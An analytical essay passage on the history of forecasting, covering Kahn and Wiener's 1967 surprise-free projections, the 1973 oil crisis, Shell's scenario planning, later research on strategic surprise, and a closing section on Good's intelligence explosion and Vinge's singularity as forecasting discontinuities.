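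The forecast of low oil prices was a surprise-free projection in Kahn and Wiener's sense, since planners had adjusted the trend using the accepted theory of the day. Morris Adelman, one of the most influential oil economists, argued that competition among exporting countries would lower prices in the long run. The theory made planners more confident in a price forecast that was already too low.

Three developments contradicted the optimistic view, and some were easier to see than others. Egypt prepared for war in secret. Its planners disguised the build-up as a large exercise, and shortly before the attack they had soldiers fish along the Suez Canal to give an impression of calm, so Western analysts could hardly have known the date.

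Second, exporting countries were gaining control of their oil and had begun to see reasons for leaving some of it in the ground. Libya cut its production from 3.7 million to 2.9 million barrels a day within five months in 1970. A dispute in Kuwait's parliament about the size of the country's reserves led the government to freeze output. Saudi Arabia's fields were losing pressure because production had outrun water injection, though only some of the oil company's engineers seem to have noticed. American officials and companies treated the Libyan cuts mainly as a bargaining tactic, and Western analysts generally assumed that no exporter would sacrifice income by selling less. In a tight market, however, selling less can raise income, since an exporter who sells 20 percent less at double the price earns 60 percent more.

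The third development was the tight oil market, which was well documented. Demand was growing fast, and the United States no longer had spare wells to open in an emergency. Anyone who extended both trends could see that small cuts in supply would soon have large effects. Leontief had expected separately projected trends to conflict, and oil was a clear case.

Scholars still disagree about how much the third development explains. Madureira describes one school that sees the decisions of Egypt and Saudi Arabia as the main cause, and another that gives most weight to the exporters' new control over their reserves. Economists such as Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argue that much of the price rise was a delayed correction, because contracts had held the price of oil down while demand boomed. They point out that the prices of other industrial commodities rose by similar amounts without an embargo.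 If they are right, careful study of existing trends would have revealed most of the danger, but it would have revealed little of it if the political decisions mattered more. The 1967 embargo had failed when supplies were ample, which suggests to me that neither political will nor a tight market would have been enough alone.

Governments had prepared mainly for a repeat of that embargo. France planned to raise its reserves from 35 days of consumption to 60, and Germany aimed for about 90. In 1973 buyers evaded the selective embargo fairly easily by exchanging suppliers and diverting cargoes. The general cut in production, about 5 million barrels a day, did much more damage.

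Madureira credits three men with coming close to forecasting the crisis. James Akins, who directed the fuels and energy office at the US State Department, and Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Shell, expected a crisis whether or not there was a war. They analysed the state of the market together with the exporters' interests. At the Central Intelligence Agency, by contrast, a separate office handled each discipline and the offices had little contact. A Senate inquiry later blamed this separation for the agency's failures. Even the three men expected the oil price only to double to about $5 by 1975 and to reach $7 or $8 by 1985. They had no clear date for the crisis, and they missed the recession and inflation that came with it. Picking out three successes afterwards also makes foresight look easier than it was. Still, they had identified real causes, so luck alone does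 not explain their success.

### Kahn's baselines after the shock

Kahn was not among the three. *Things to Come* (1972), which he wrote with his Hudson colleague B. Bruce-Briggs, still used the multifold trend. *Hudson Standard World #1*, a memorandum for Hudson's corporate clients written eleven months after the war began, is the clearest evidence of what he thought about oil. In it, Kahn and Martel (1974) wrote that the world had been through "a shattering experience of broken expectations" over the oil producers, and neither claimed to have expected it.

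They did report that Hudson had been giving odds on a deep world depression in the 1970s. The odds were 5 to 1 against before the war, 3 to 1 in early 1974 and 2 to 1 by September (chances of about 17, 25 and 33 percent). Hudson had therefore taken the risk of a slump seriously before the shock, but giving a depression a one-in-six chance does not show that Kahn foresaw an oil crisis.

The doubled risk had little effect on the baseline. For 1975 to 1985, Kahn and Martel expected the fastest average world economic growth in history, perhaps 6 percent a year, "barring extreme mismanagement or bad luck". World Bank figures put actual growth at a little over 3 percent. Kahn and Martel listed inflation, monetary disorder and expensive commodities among the problems of a booming decade, but did not treat them as reasons to expect slower growth. They recognised that about 900 million people in poor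 countries might suffer severely from the price of fuel, fertiliser and food.

They were better on the causes of scarcity. They blamed heavy demand and cartel-like behaviour by producers, denied that the world was running out of resources, and expected a surplus by about 1985. Oil prices collapsed in 1986. A company that trusted this part of the memorandum would have been right about the end of the decade, but it would first have had to survive the second shock.

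Kahn kept his method but changed more than the numbers. The multifold trend now had sixteen elements, including one for environmental limits and government intervention in markets. Depression, which he and Wiener had left to a late chapter of nightmares, now had its own scenario, *Hudson Standard World #2*. Kahn also used odds, which he had once thought scenarios didn't need. He and Martel still began with a "surprise-free, largely business-as-usual" projection. Their section on surprises is a single sentence, in which they promise to deal with them later.

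Hudson was also beginning to use its baseline for persuasion. In a funding proposal of October 1974, the institute proposed to document and then "promulgate" an image of the future, which it wrote that most of the world's intellectuals should share by 1977. The proposal survives with the memorandum in the files of Richard Cheney, then an aide to President Ford. Hudson wanted to counter *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome that warned of overpopulation and exhausted resources, and feared that pessimism might itself cause a disaster. Wanting to convert readers to its baseline gave Hudson less reason to look for the baseline's weak points.

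The study led to *The Next 200 Years* (1976). The *Publisher's Synopsis* (2023), as reproduced on a blog, describes the book as both a projection of abundance and a strategy for reaching it, with a chapter on the move from exhaustible to inexhaustible energy. In a review of futurism for *Time* when the book appeared, Stefan Kanfer quoted Adam Yarmolinsky of the University of Massachusetts, who asked whether people should worry more about immediate obstacles than about a target centuries away. The question was fair, because a decade of stagflation can ruin a company or a government even though it is barely visible on a two-hundred-year chart.

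In *World Economic Development* (1979), Kahn conceded that the pace had changed, treating 1973 as the end of the long post-war boom and calling the period that followed an *époque de malaise*. In *The Coming Boom* (1982) he predicted an American revival, and output grew by about 7 percent in 1984. However, recovery from a deep recession is fairly easy to predict, and the timing does little to support the earlier expectation of record growth.

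### Comparing 1967 with 2000

Population is the simplest part of the 1967 projection to check. The outcomes in this table come from United Nations estimates, the US census and official figures for national output.

| Quantity in 2000 | Figure given in 1967 | Outcome | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, surprise-free | 6.4 billion | 6.1 billion | 5% too high |
| World population, naive | 7.2 billion | 6.1 billion | 18% too high |
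| US population | 320 million | 281 million | 14% too high |
| US GNP, in 1965 dollars | Nearly $4,000 billion | $2,200 billion | 80% too high |

Kahn and Wiener's adjustment for slower population growth removed nearly three-quarters of the error in the naive projection. Theory helped here, though it had misled the oil forecasters. Demographers could draw on the experience of countries where birth rates had already fallen, while Adelman's followers had to predict how governments would behave in a market whose rules were changing.

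The GNP comparison needs a calculation because Kahn and Wiener used 1965 dollars. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's series for gross domestic product, which differs little from GNP in the United States, shows that real output multiplied by about 3.15 between 1965 and 2000. Starting from the 1965 figure of $692 billion:

- Output in 2000: 692 × 3.15 ≈ $2,180 billion
- Average growth: 3.15^(1/35) − 1 ≈ 3.3 percent a year, against the 5.1 percent needed to reach $4,000 billion

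The outcome lies within Kahn and Wiener's range of "reasonable uncertainty", but a long way from their best estimate near the top.

The shocks of the 1970s explain only part of this gap. Between 1965 and 1973 the economy grew by about 3.95 percent a year. If it had kept that pace until 2000, output would have reached 692 × 1.0395^35, or roughly $2,700 billion, and the best estimate would still have been about $1,300 billion too high. The slowdown after 1973 accounts for the remaining $500 billion, a little over a quarter of the total error.

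Most of the error was therefore present from the start. The American economy grew by more than 5 percent in both 1964 and 1965, and forecasters working soon afterwards could easily have mistaken a boom for a trend. The calculation is approximate, since a war and a recession also affected growth between 1965 and 1973, but the difference is too large for that to change the conclusion.

A projection can also be right about the endpoint but wrong about the path to it. In 1998 imported oil cost American refiners less, after inflation, than it had in 1973, though the price had risen again by 2000. A 1967 forecast of cheap oil at the end of the century would therefore have been partly right, but little help to an electricity company that had ordered oil-fired power stations in 1972. Kahn and Wiener came close on world population in 2000 and were right that its growth would slow, but they were wrong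 about both the path and the endpoint for the US economy.

### The defence that it was not a forecast

Kahn and Wiener's defenders can reply that accuracy is the wrong test of a surprise-free projection. The two authors said they were not trying to predict particular aspects of the future, and Kahn and Martel repeated the warning in 1974. They called their outline a device for exploring trends and organising disagreement.

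The defence covers the projected political map of 2000, which still contained the Soviet Union and East Germany, but not the best estimate for American GNP. Kahn and Martel also weakened their disclaimer by adding that they would be "much less surprised" if events followed the outline than if they did not, which is an expectation even though they gave no percentage.

Readers took the projections as expectations too. In *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's reviewer of *The Year 2000* understood that the book described several possible futures, and he mentioned the risk of nuclear war. But he reported political stability as "likely", and repeated the projections of a $21,000 median family income and a four-day working week without mentioning that they assumed there would be no depressions. Revelle had described the same thing happening to the 1935 population projection.

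The GNP figure has a serious defect even as a norm for comparison. A historian who used it to measure the damage done by the events of the 1970s would get about $1,800 billion, the difference between the baseline and the outcome, while the pace of growth before the shock suggests a figure nearer $500 billion.

### The hundred innovations

The accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's list of technical innovations varied by field. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the version in their book and found that fewer than half of the hundred items were good and timely. The proportion was about 80 percent in computers and communication and below half in every other field.

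*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), an analysis for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, describes Albright's procedure. Eight experts independently rated each item on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that left them wondering what the authors had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was at least "good", and about 45 percent qualified. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, direct broadcasts from satellites and the many applications of lasers. The worst included human hibernation, inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

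A score of 45 percent is hard to interpret on its own. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same items were, so there is no other score to compare it with. Many entries were also vague. The judges disagreed widely about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", for example.

The score is easier to compare with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that one could find a responsible expert to call each innovation very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Muehlhauser concluded that they must have thought each of the original hundred more than 83 percent likely, because they described a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which implies chances between about 17 and 83 percent. He therefore rejected a milder reading, that they merely thought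 most of the hundred had a good chance.

That last step is a little too strict, because the least certain items on the first list might have overlapped with the most certain on the second. But in their article Kahn and Wiener said that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all hundred areas. Even if they had expected only seventy successes, they would have been much too confident. Statements with betting odds attached are also difficult to describe as mere norms for comparison.

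Albright attributed the success in computing and communication to steady trends that were already visible in 1967. Equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper. Lower costs brought in more users, whose new applications and improvements kept the trend going. He recommended that forecasters look for the same pattern elsewhere.

A trend's steadiness alone would have been a poor basis for a forecast. The top speed of transport had also been rising for more than a century, and Kahn and Wiener mentioned the possibility of crossing an ocean by rocket in half an hour. In 2000 the fastest airliner in service was Concorde, designed in the 1960s. Faster flight remained expensive, so it never gained the growing body of users and contributors that sustained progress in computing. The useful part of Albright's explanation is therefore the mechanism behind the trend. A forecaster in 1967 could have asked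 whether each improvement was making the next one cheaper, though it would have been harder to know how long that would last.

The 80 percent figure also measures only whether an innovation had arrived by the end of the century. An innovation that appeared in 1970 and one that appeared in 1999 could both count as successes, although a company deciding when to invest would have needed to know roughly when each would appear.

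## Shell's alternative and the later study of surprise, 1971 to 2005

Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two of the three analysts who came close to forecasting the oil crisis, knew Kahn's method first-hand from a 1967 exercise at the Hudson Institute that looked ahead to 2000 and tested whether growth could go on forever. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history that draws on Wack's papers in Oxford, describes the two futures that Royal Dutch/Shell took from the exercise. In Hudson's standard world, which Shell renamed the "Belle Epoque", economies kept growing, there was no general shortage of raw materials, and multinational companies dominated trade by the end of the century. In the "world of internal contradictions", an oil shortage led governments to take control of energy markets, and the big oil companies declined as the coal companies had before them.

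The new name was an odd choice, since Kahn and Wiener had used it for the boom of 1901 to 1913, which ended in a world war. Over the next six years, Shell's planners kept a surprise-free future in their scenario sets but gradually stopped using it as their baseline.

### The managers' own view

Shell planned at the time with the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system from 1965 that projected existing trends six years ahead. Oil projects take longer than that, so the company asked a dozen of its largest businesses to look ahead fifteen years. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that these businesses concluded the world would soon have almost no spare capacity to produce oil. The Middle East would have to supply whatever other regions could not, and its governments would limit production long before it met forecast demand.

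Wack, then at Shell's French company, had been trying out scenarios on a smaller problem. Natural gas in France might be plentiful or scarce, and the government might open the oil market or keep favouring national companies, which gave four combinations. The exercise disappointed him because each scenario pointed to an obvious strategy, the strategies conflicted, and nobody had learned which one to choose.

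Shell's first formal round of scenarios, which it ran as an experiment in 1971 alongside the old planning system, had the same weakness. It contained four scenarios:

- a surprise-free future, taken almost whole from the old planning system;
- a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took on each barrel, expected in 1975 when an agreement signed in Tehran came up for renegotiation, with slower economic growth as a result;
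- economic growth at half the surprise-free rate;
- a shift from oil to coal and nuclear power.

Wack thought that surprise-free scenarios rarely come true, but he considered one essential in any set because managers recognised their own expectations in it and would have rejected a set of entirely unfamiliar futures. Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, had started from the surprise-free future because they thought it the least improbable.

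Those beliefs were common outside Shell too. Wack reprinted a *Harvard Business Review* survey from early 1971 in which American executives expected inflation of about 4.5 percent a year for the rest of the decade and no recession worse than the one of 1960–61. Much like Kahn and Wiener, they thought higher government spending had made the economy more "recession-proof".

Shell's managers asked what they were supposed to do with the four scenarios. They were used to uncertainty, since they regularly risked millions of dollars on wells that might be dry. But when they decided where to drill, they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and ways of spreading the risk. With the scenarios, they had four possible outcomes and no way to judge between them.

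### What the oil producers would want

To give managers such a basis, Wack's team studied the governments that owned the oil and asked how much each would want to produce. The old forecasts were based on how much oil consumers would need and on the assumption that producers would supply it.

Shell's planners expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years, while discoveries exceeded production, and then to shrink. The number of years the reserves would last fell steeply in all four scenarios. An Iranian government acting in its own interest would at some point prefer higher prices to higher output, and Wack remarked that Shell's planners would have done the same in Iran's position.

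Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, and by the oil companies' logic it would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Unless world growth was slow, this would earn the government more than it could usefully spend. Inflation and devaluation would erode the surplus if it was kept in a bank, whereas oil left in the ground might gain value.

Wack then compared the exporters' reserves with their "absorptive capacity", their ability to spend oil income productively. Indonesia had a large population and needed the money, but it lacked Saudi Arabia's reserves. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had the reserves but little use for more income. He concluded that no country had both the oil and a strong motive to produce it at the rate the surprise-free scenario required.

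Rising demand for oil made the problem urgent. The world's oil imports had grown for years by about one million barrels a day annually, and later by two million, and forecasters expected much larger increases from the mid-1970s. In the United States, oil production had peaked and natural gas production had levelled off, so imported oil had to cover most of the growth in energy use. Japan's oil demand was rising by about 20 percent a year.

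### The three miracles

In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top management six new scenarios in two families. The A scenarios began with a disruption of the oil supply in 1975. The B scenarios assumed that the world would somehow have enough energy.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Private enterprise solves the supply problem |
| A2 | Governments intervene to solve it |
| A3 | Nobody solves it, and an energy crisis follows |
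| B1 | About ten years of slow economic growth keep demand down to the available supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions, and consumers cut their use of oil at once |
| B3 | Supply rises to meet the forecast demand |

The team considered the A family more likely. They wrote the B family mainly to show managers what they would have to believe to keep expanding. Slow growth had looked plausible in the downturn of 1971 but much less so as a boom began in 1972, and voters were unlikely to accept a decade of high unemployment. Wack included B2, in which the world muddles through, because the worst does not always happen, though he admitted that he could not rationally justify it.

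B3 came closest to the company's working assumptions, and the team called it the "three miracles" scenario. The first miracle was geological. Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30 percent chance of yielding the necessary reserves, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would. The second was political, because every major producer would have to use up its oil to suit consumers. The third was a long run of luck without a war in the region, an accident or an unusually strong year for demand, any of which would be enough to cause a shortage because there would be no spare capacity.

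The same test can be applied to any baseline:

1. State the baseline precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. List everything that must be true for it to hold, including events that must not happen and things that other people must agree to do.
3. Judge each condition on its own evidence. If it concerns someone's behaviour, judge it from that person's point of view.
4. Judge the conditions together, by asking how likely each one is if the others hold.

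For three conditions, the last step amounts to:

P(baseline) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

The baseline can't be more likely than its least likely condition, but how much less likely it is depends on how the conditions are connected. Suppose three oil regions each have a 30 percent chance of yielding enough oil. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If a single advance in drilling would decide all three, the chance is close to 30 percent. The exploration staff could reasonably treat geology in Africa and Alaska as largely independent, but the exporting governments watched and imitated one another, so independence is a poorer assumption for them.

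The case against B3 is hard to reconcile with the planners' dislike of probabilities. It was strong because the probabilities of its unlikely conditions multiply, and that is an argument from probability even if nobody writes down the numbers. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by two former Shell insiders, Newland and Wack wanted their scenarios to be plausible and avoided saying how probable they were. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds support for this preference in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who replaced probability with the degree of surprise a person would feel at an event. In Shackle's system, however, a combination of unrelated events is only as surprising as its most surprising member, so three mildly surprising conditions would never amount to a miracle.

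A critic can also abuse the test, because every detailed future depends on many conditions, and dividing them finely enough can make any baseline look miraculous. A fair comparison applies the test to the rival future at the same level of detail. Wack did part of this when he asked what could delay the disruption. He found only two possibilities, a new Middle East-sized oil discovery in a country able to spend the income or consuming countries seizing producing ones, and he ruled out both. But he was less strict about the date. A disruption in 1975 required the producers to wait for the Tehran renegotiation, and they acted in October 1973.

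Kahn and Wiener could have applied the test to their best estimate of American output in 2000. They had discussed some of its conditions separately, but seeing all of them together might have persuaded them to choose a lower figure.

### Predetermined elements

Wack called an event a "predetermined element" if it has already happened, or almost certainly will, but its consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows about the rain can tell that a flood will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. The flood would surprise someone in Benares who watched only the river.

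Oil worked in a similar way, though more slowly. In an imaginary market, consumers use 50 million barrels a day and producers can supply 60 million. Demand grows by 7 percent a year and capacity by 3 percent. Both growth rates stay constant, but spare capacity shrinks from 10 million barrels a day to about 8 million after one year, 4 million after three and 2 million after four, and runs out during the fifth. For four years, someone who tracks only the price may notice nothing, because producers can still replace any lost supply. After that, a small interruption is enough to raise the price sharply.

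A break can follow from trends already under way. Leontief had made a similar point when he told the Commission on the Year 2000 that separately projected trends would conflict. Wack thought planners should expect the discontinuity where the trends conflicted. Forecasters will miss it if they extend one trend at a time or treat all discontinuities as accidents from outside.

By 1973 Wack's team at Shell regarded a large rise in the price of oil as predetermined, although they did not know when it would come or how high the price would go. They included this disruption in their surprise-free scenario because a future without it would have been surprising. Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, had excluded disruptions from their surprise-free future. The team called its main scenarios that year the Rapids, comparing Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend.

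Shell kept the old expectation of steady growth in two "phantom" scenarios, in which growth continued for another five or fifteen years. A new oil installation typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. Shell used the phantoms to estimate how much it would regret preparing for a disruption that came late. This was a better use of a trend-based future than treating it as a forecast, because it addressed a sceptical manager's main objection. It also let the company compare the consequences of expecting the disruption too early or too late without agreeing on when it would happen.

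Wack warned that there are rarely enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast, and that errors usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. Predetermined elements are also easier to identify in hindsight, and a planner who mistakes a probable event for a predetermined one will again have an overconfident baseline. Historians still disagree about whether market conditions or political decisions mattered more in the 1973 oil price rise. If political decisions did, the rise was less predetermined than Wack thought.

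### How much Shell foresaw, and how much it changed

Wack's articles in the *Harvard Business Review* helped make Shell the standard success story of scenario planning. But Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work, found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, and called its reputation for foreseeing the oil crises a mythology. They also quoted the company historian Keetie Sluyterman, who said only that Shell was perhaps quicker than others to catch on to changes such as the rise of China.

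This verdict may be a little harsh on the early work. Shell's planners had identified the tight market and the exporters' interests before the war, and they had warned Western governments. But the warning was less precise than the legend suggests. Most of the scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, and two of the 1973 scenarios on the likelihood of an energy shortage came out in October, about when the war began. Wack later listed an economic slowdown and higher inflation among the features of the Rapids, whereas Madureira concluded that the planners had missed the recession and inflation. Wack's account is weak evidence here because he was a participant writing twelve years later.

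Foreseeing a crisis also does little for a company that fails to act on it. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the following months, even though the audiences had seemed appreciative. He decided that the scenarios had not changed how managers thought the oil market worked, and he designed later ones to do so. Most of the remaining doubters were not convinced until the embargo of October 1973.

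In *Case study*, Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023) give the clearest example of a decision. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, saw that customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas if oil became expensive, but motorists had no substitute for petrol. He proposed building more "cracking" plants, which turn heavy oil into lighter products. The policy was extremely expensive, but it proved very profitable when prices rose. Choufoer came up with the idea himself, and the scenarios made it easier to defend.

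Shell (2013) estimated that it gained billions of dollars from its 1973 scenarios, mainly by selling or choosing not to replace refineries and other installations. This is the company's assessment of its own method, and nobody can observe what its managers would have done without scenarios. An article in strategy+business cites expensive investments that failed in the 1970s and 1980s, which the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, and that the company nearly ended the practice at least three times in more than 45 years. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, consider Shell's later scenarios less farsighted than the early ones but more influential, because senior leaders took more responsibility for them.

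Andersson questions whether anticipation was the scenarios' main purpose. She argues that Shell used them to defend its position when exporting countries claimed control of their oil and environmentalists spoke of limits to growth. The planners looked for ways to divide the exporters by using their conflicting interests, and they contrasted an orderly world led by multinational companies with a chaotic one run by governments. Her argument helps explain what the planners chose to analyse, but it doesn't show that their analysis of oil producers was wrong. Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario archive about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concluded that Shell did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. Warming from carbon dioxide already in the air is a very good example of a predetermined element. Revelle had explained the carbon dioxide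 problem to Kahn's colleagues in 1965.

Evidence from other companies does little to settle whether scenarios work. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 works on the subject, only one of which tested how scenarios affect company performance. In that study, British information technology firms that used scenarios earned better profits, though profitable firms may simply have more money to spend on planners. Results for water companies were mixed. In a laboratory experiment described in the review, people who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which suggests that scenarios can reduce overconfidence even if they do not improve foresight.

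### Weak signals and outdated assumptions

Shell's approach depended on a few unusually talented people who studied one industry. From the mid-1970s, researchers looked for methods that other organisations could use to deal with surprise.

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management scholar Igor Ansoff also started from the oil crisis, noting that it had surprised large companies even though forecasts of Arab action were publicly available. He argued that companies using conventional planning wait for information precise enough to calculate costs and returns, and by then it may be too late to act. He proposed that companies respond in stages. When managers have only a vague sense of a threat, they can watch it more closely. As they learn its source and possible form, they can make the company more flexible, leaving expensive measures until they know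 more.

An oil company that noticed Libya's production cuts in 1970 could have started by tracking how exporters spent their income, then hired tankers for shorter periods, long before it had to decide whether to sell a refinery. Ansoff showed that useful preparation can begin before anyone believes a particular forecast. He was less successful at explaining how to recognise the right signals. The failure of the 1967 embargo was also a signal, but it suggested the opposite of what Libya's cuts did. Better detection also would not have helped the two-thirds of Shell's decision centres that had heard a strong and detailed warning and carried on as before.

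To find out why forecasts fail, the political scientist William Ascher compared several decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with actual outcomes. In *Forecasting* (1978), he reported that accuracy depended much more on a forecast's core assumptions than on its method. An elaborate model with outdated assumptions did no better than a simple one. Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping an assumption after evidence has contradicted it. Population forecasters, for example, went on assuming the low birth rates of the 1930s after the post-war baby boom had begun.

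Wack gave a similar example from his own industry. In 1978, five years after the first shock, a major oil company well respected for its forecasting published a range for future oil demand, and actual demand in 1984 was far outside it. People keep old assumptions partly because they usually work. Wack cited an analysis by Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who found that the best-known forecasters of the American economy had done quite well for more than half of the period since 1970. Their large errors came when the economy changed course. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was 2.1 percent growth for 1982, but output fell by 1.8 percent.

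Forecasters can use Ascher's finding to decide where to look for errors, and it explains why a recent forecast is usually more accurate than an old one. But they can't tell from an assumption's age whether it is wrong. Kahn and Wiener's estimate of American growth had the opposite problem, since it was too close to the rate of two recent boom years. Ascher's advice to update assumptions also works best after a break has begun to appear in the data. By then, a company that needs years to build a refinery may already have committed its money.

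### Types of surprise

The physicist Harvey Brooks, who wrote widely on science policy, tried to sort surprises by form. In *The Typology of Surprises in Technology, Institutions, and Development* (1986) he distinguished:

- unexpected single events, such as the oil shocks, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, or a revolution;
- breaks in long-term trends, such as the faster growth of American oil imports between 1966 and 1973, or the start of stagflation;
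- the sudden arrival of new information in political debate, such as the discovery that industrial chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

Brooks's examples are as useful as his categories because several are causally linked. Faster growth in American imports tightened the oil market, which made the embargo and production cuts more effective, and the price shock contributed to stagflation. Writers can use Brooks's list to check whether a scenario includes only dramatic events and omits slow breaks, which are easier to overlook. The typology doesn't identify which surprises are likely or what might cause them. Brooks could confidently categorize an event only after it had happened.

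In *Imaginable Surprise in Global Change Science* (1998), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, B. L. Turner and Holly Morehouse Garriga addressed a more basic objection, that nobody can plan for a surprise because an event someone has planned for is no longer surprising. They agreed that this is true of surprise in the strict sense. But most of what people call surprises are departures from what a particular group expects, and someone outside the group may have imagined them. The cuts in oil production surprised most Western planners but not the governments that ordered them.

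A group can therefore look for surprises by asking people who do not share its expectations, much as Wack did when he considered the oil market from the viewpoint of Tehran and Riyadh. Schneider and his colleagues added that people can sometimes recognise conditions that make surprises more likely without knowing what the surprise will be. For instance, the faster greenhouse gases build up, the greater the chance that the climate will respond abruptly. A planner can then keep more in reserve without choosing a particular disaster to prepare for. However, people can imagine any number of surprises, and the concept of imaginable surprise offers little help in choosing which ones deserve a scenario.

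Futurists of the 1990s popularised "wild cards", unlikely events with very large consequences. John Petersen's *Out of the Blue* (1997) collected dozens of them, including an asteroid impact, and ranked them by their effects. Wild cards let a planning group discuss things that would otherwise sound foolish and find out, with little effort, whether a strategy would survive a shock.

The label can also make the group underrate the danger. If each of fifty independent wild cards has a 1 percent chance of happening in the next decade, the chance of at least one is about 39 percent. Planners also tend to add a wild card to a world that otherwise continues as before, so they learn about the shock but not about the developments that might lead to it. Postma and Liebl, whose work the European Environment Agency summarises, recommend asking what would have to happen for the unlikely future to come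 about, which is Shell's test in reverse. Sometimes most of the conditions turn out to be in place already, and the event was more likely than planners had assumed.

### How often scenario writers include a break

By 2005, scenario writers had three decades of advice about surprise. Philip van Notten and colleagues examined 22 scenario studies for discontinuities. According to the agency's summary of their article, *The Future Shocks* (2005), exactly half of the studies included one.

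Of the eleven studies that included a discontinuity, seven explored the future to raise awareness, and the other four were meant to help people identify where they could influence events. Ten of the eleven relied mainly on group discussion and qualitative judgement. None of the sampled studies that used models included a discontinuity.

Half of the twenty-two studies introduced no discontinuities, which is striking because Wilkinson and Kupers regard introducing them as perhaps the greatest strength of scenarios compared with forecasts. However, the sample is too small to establish a rate for the whole field, and a count of discontinuities doesn't measure how seriously each study treated them.

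An earlier review by an American commission on national security, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, was even less encouraging. The twenty scenario studies it examined in 1999 all tended to extrapolate the concerns of the day, although five followed Shell's method closely and six used variants of it. Using the method evidently did not guarantee the kind of analysis that Wack's team had done on the oil producers.

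The version of the method that spread may be part of the reason. Most practitioners choose two important uncertainties, use them as the axes of a grid and write one scenario for each quadrant. Wack had done much the same in France before he decided that the exercise taught him little. Wilkinson and Kupers note that such grids were never central to Shell's practice. Postma and Liebl argue that they tend to exclude surprising developments, because writers discard combinations of trends that look inconsistent. For example, writers could easily have discarded stagflation in 1967, when most economists expected high unemployment to keep inflation down.

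*Global Discontinuity*, a later article on worldwide scenario studies, lists other reasons for the preference for continuity, including gradualist theories of change, scientific caution, close ties to policymaking and the appeal of easily quantified futures. The last reason fits van Notten's finding about models. A modeller estimates relationships from past data and usually holds them fixed, so the model will produce a break only if someone deliberately adds one.

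Shell built a model of the world energy system for its 2007 scenarios. Within a few years, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident had produced conditions the model could not represent. The financial crisis of 2008 did not fit the model either, but the planners had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession. When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, they could present recession scenarios to Shell's executive committee within days.

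## The intelligence explosion as the central case, 1965 to 2025

In 1965, while the Commission on the Year 2000 was debating baselines, the British statistician I. J. Good published an argument for expecting a discontinuity. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on each machine in turn building a better one. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

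Kahn and Wiener expected something milder over the same period. Their hundred innovations included computers that would help with professional work and serve "to some degree" as a general intellectual collaborator. They put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of 25 less likely innovations. Neither entry had much effect on the rest of the Standard World. A computer that helps with design could help design its successor, but Kahn and Wiener did not include that feedback in their projection.

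In 2000 computers were useful assistants and nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine, so Good was wrong about the date. The rest of his argument is a conditional projection, and nothing that happened before 2000 tested it. But it has a gap. Earlier designers will already have used the easy improvements, so a better designer also faces a harder problem. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get better, each machine will take longer to produce than the last, and progress will slow.

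### Forecasting beyond the explosion

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought the explosion would end forecasting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Once it arrived, people would have to discard their models, because minds they could not understand would be making the important decisions. He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, when they tried to imagine the distant future and met "an opaque wall". If Vinge was right, a scenario writer has to stop at the explosion or leave it out. The continued trend then becomes the baseline because nobody can write the alternative.

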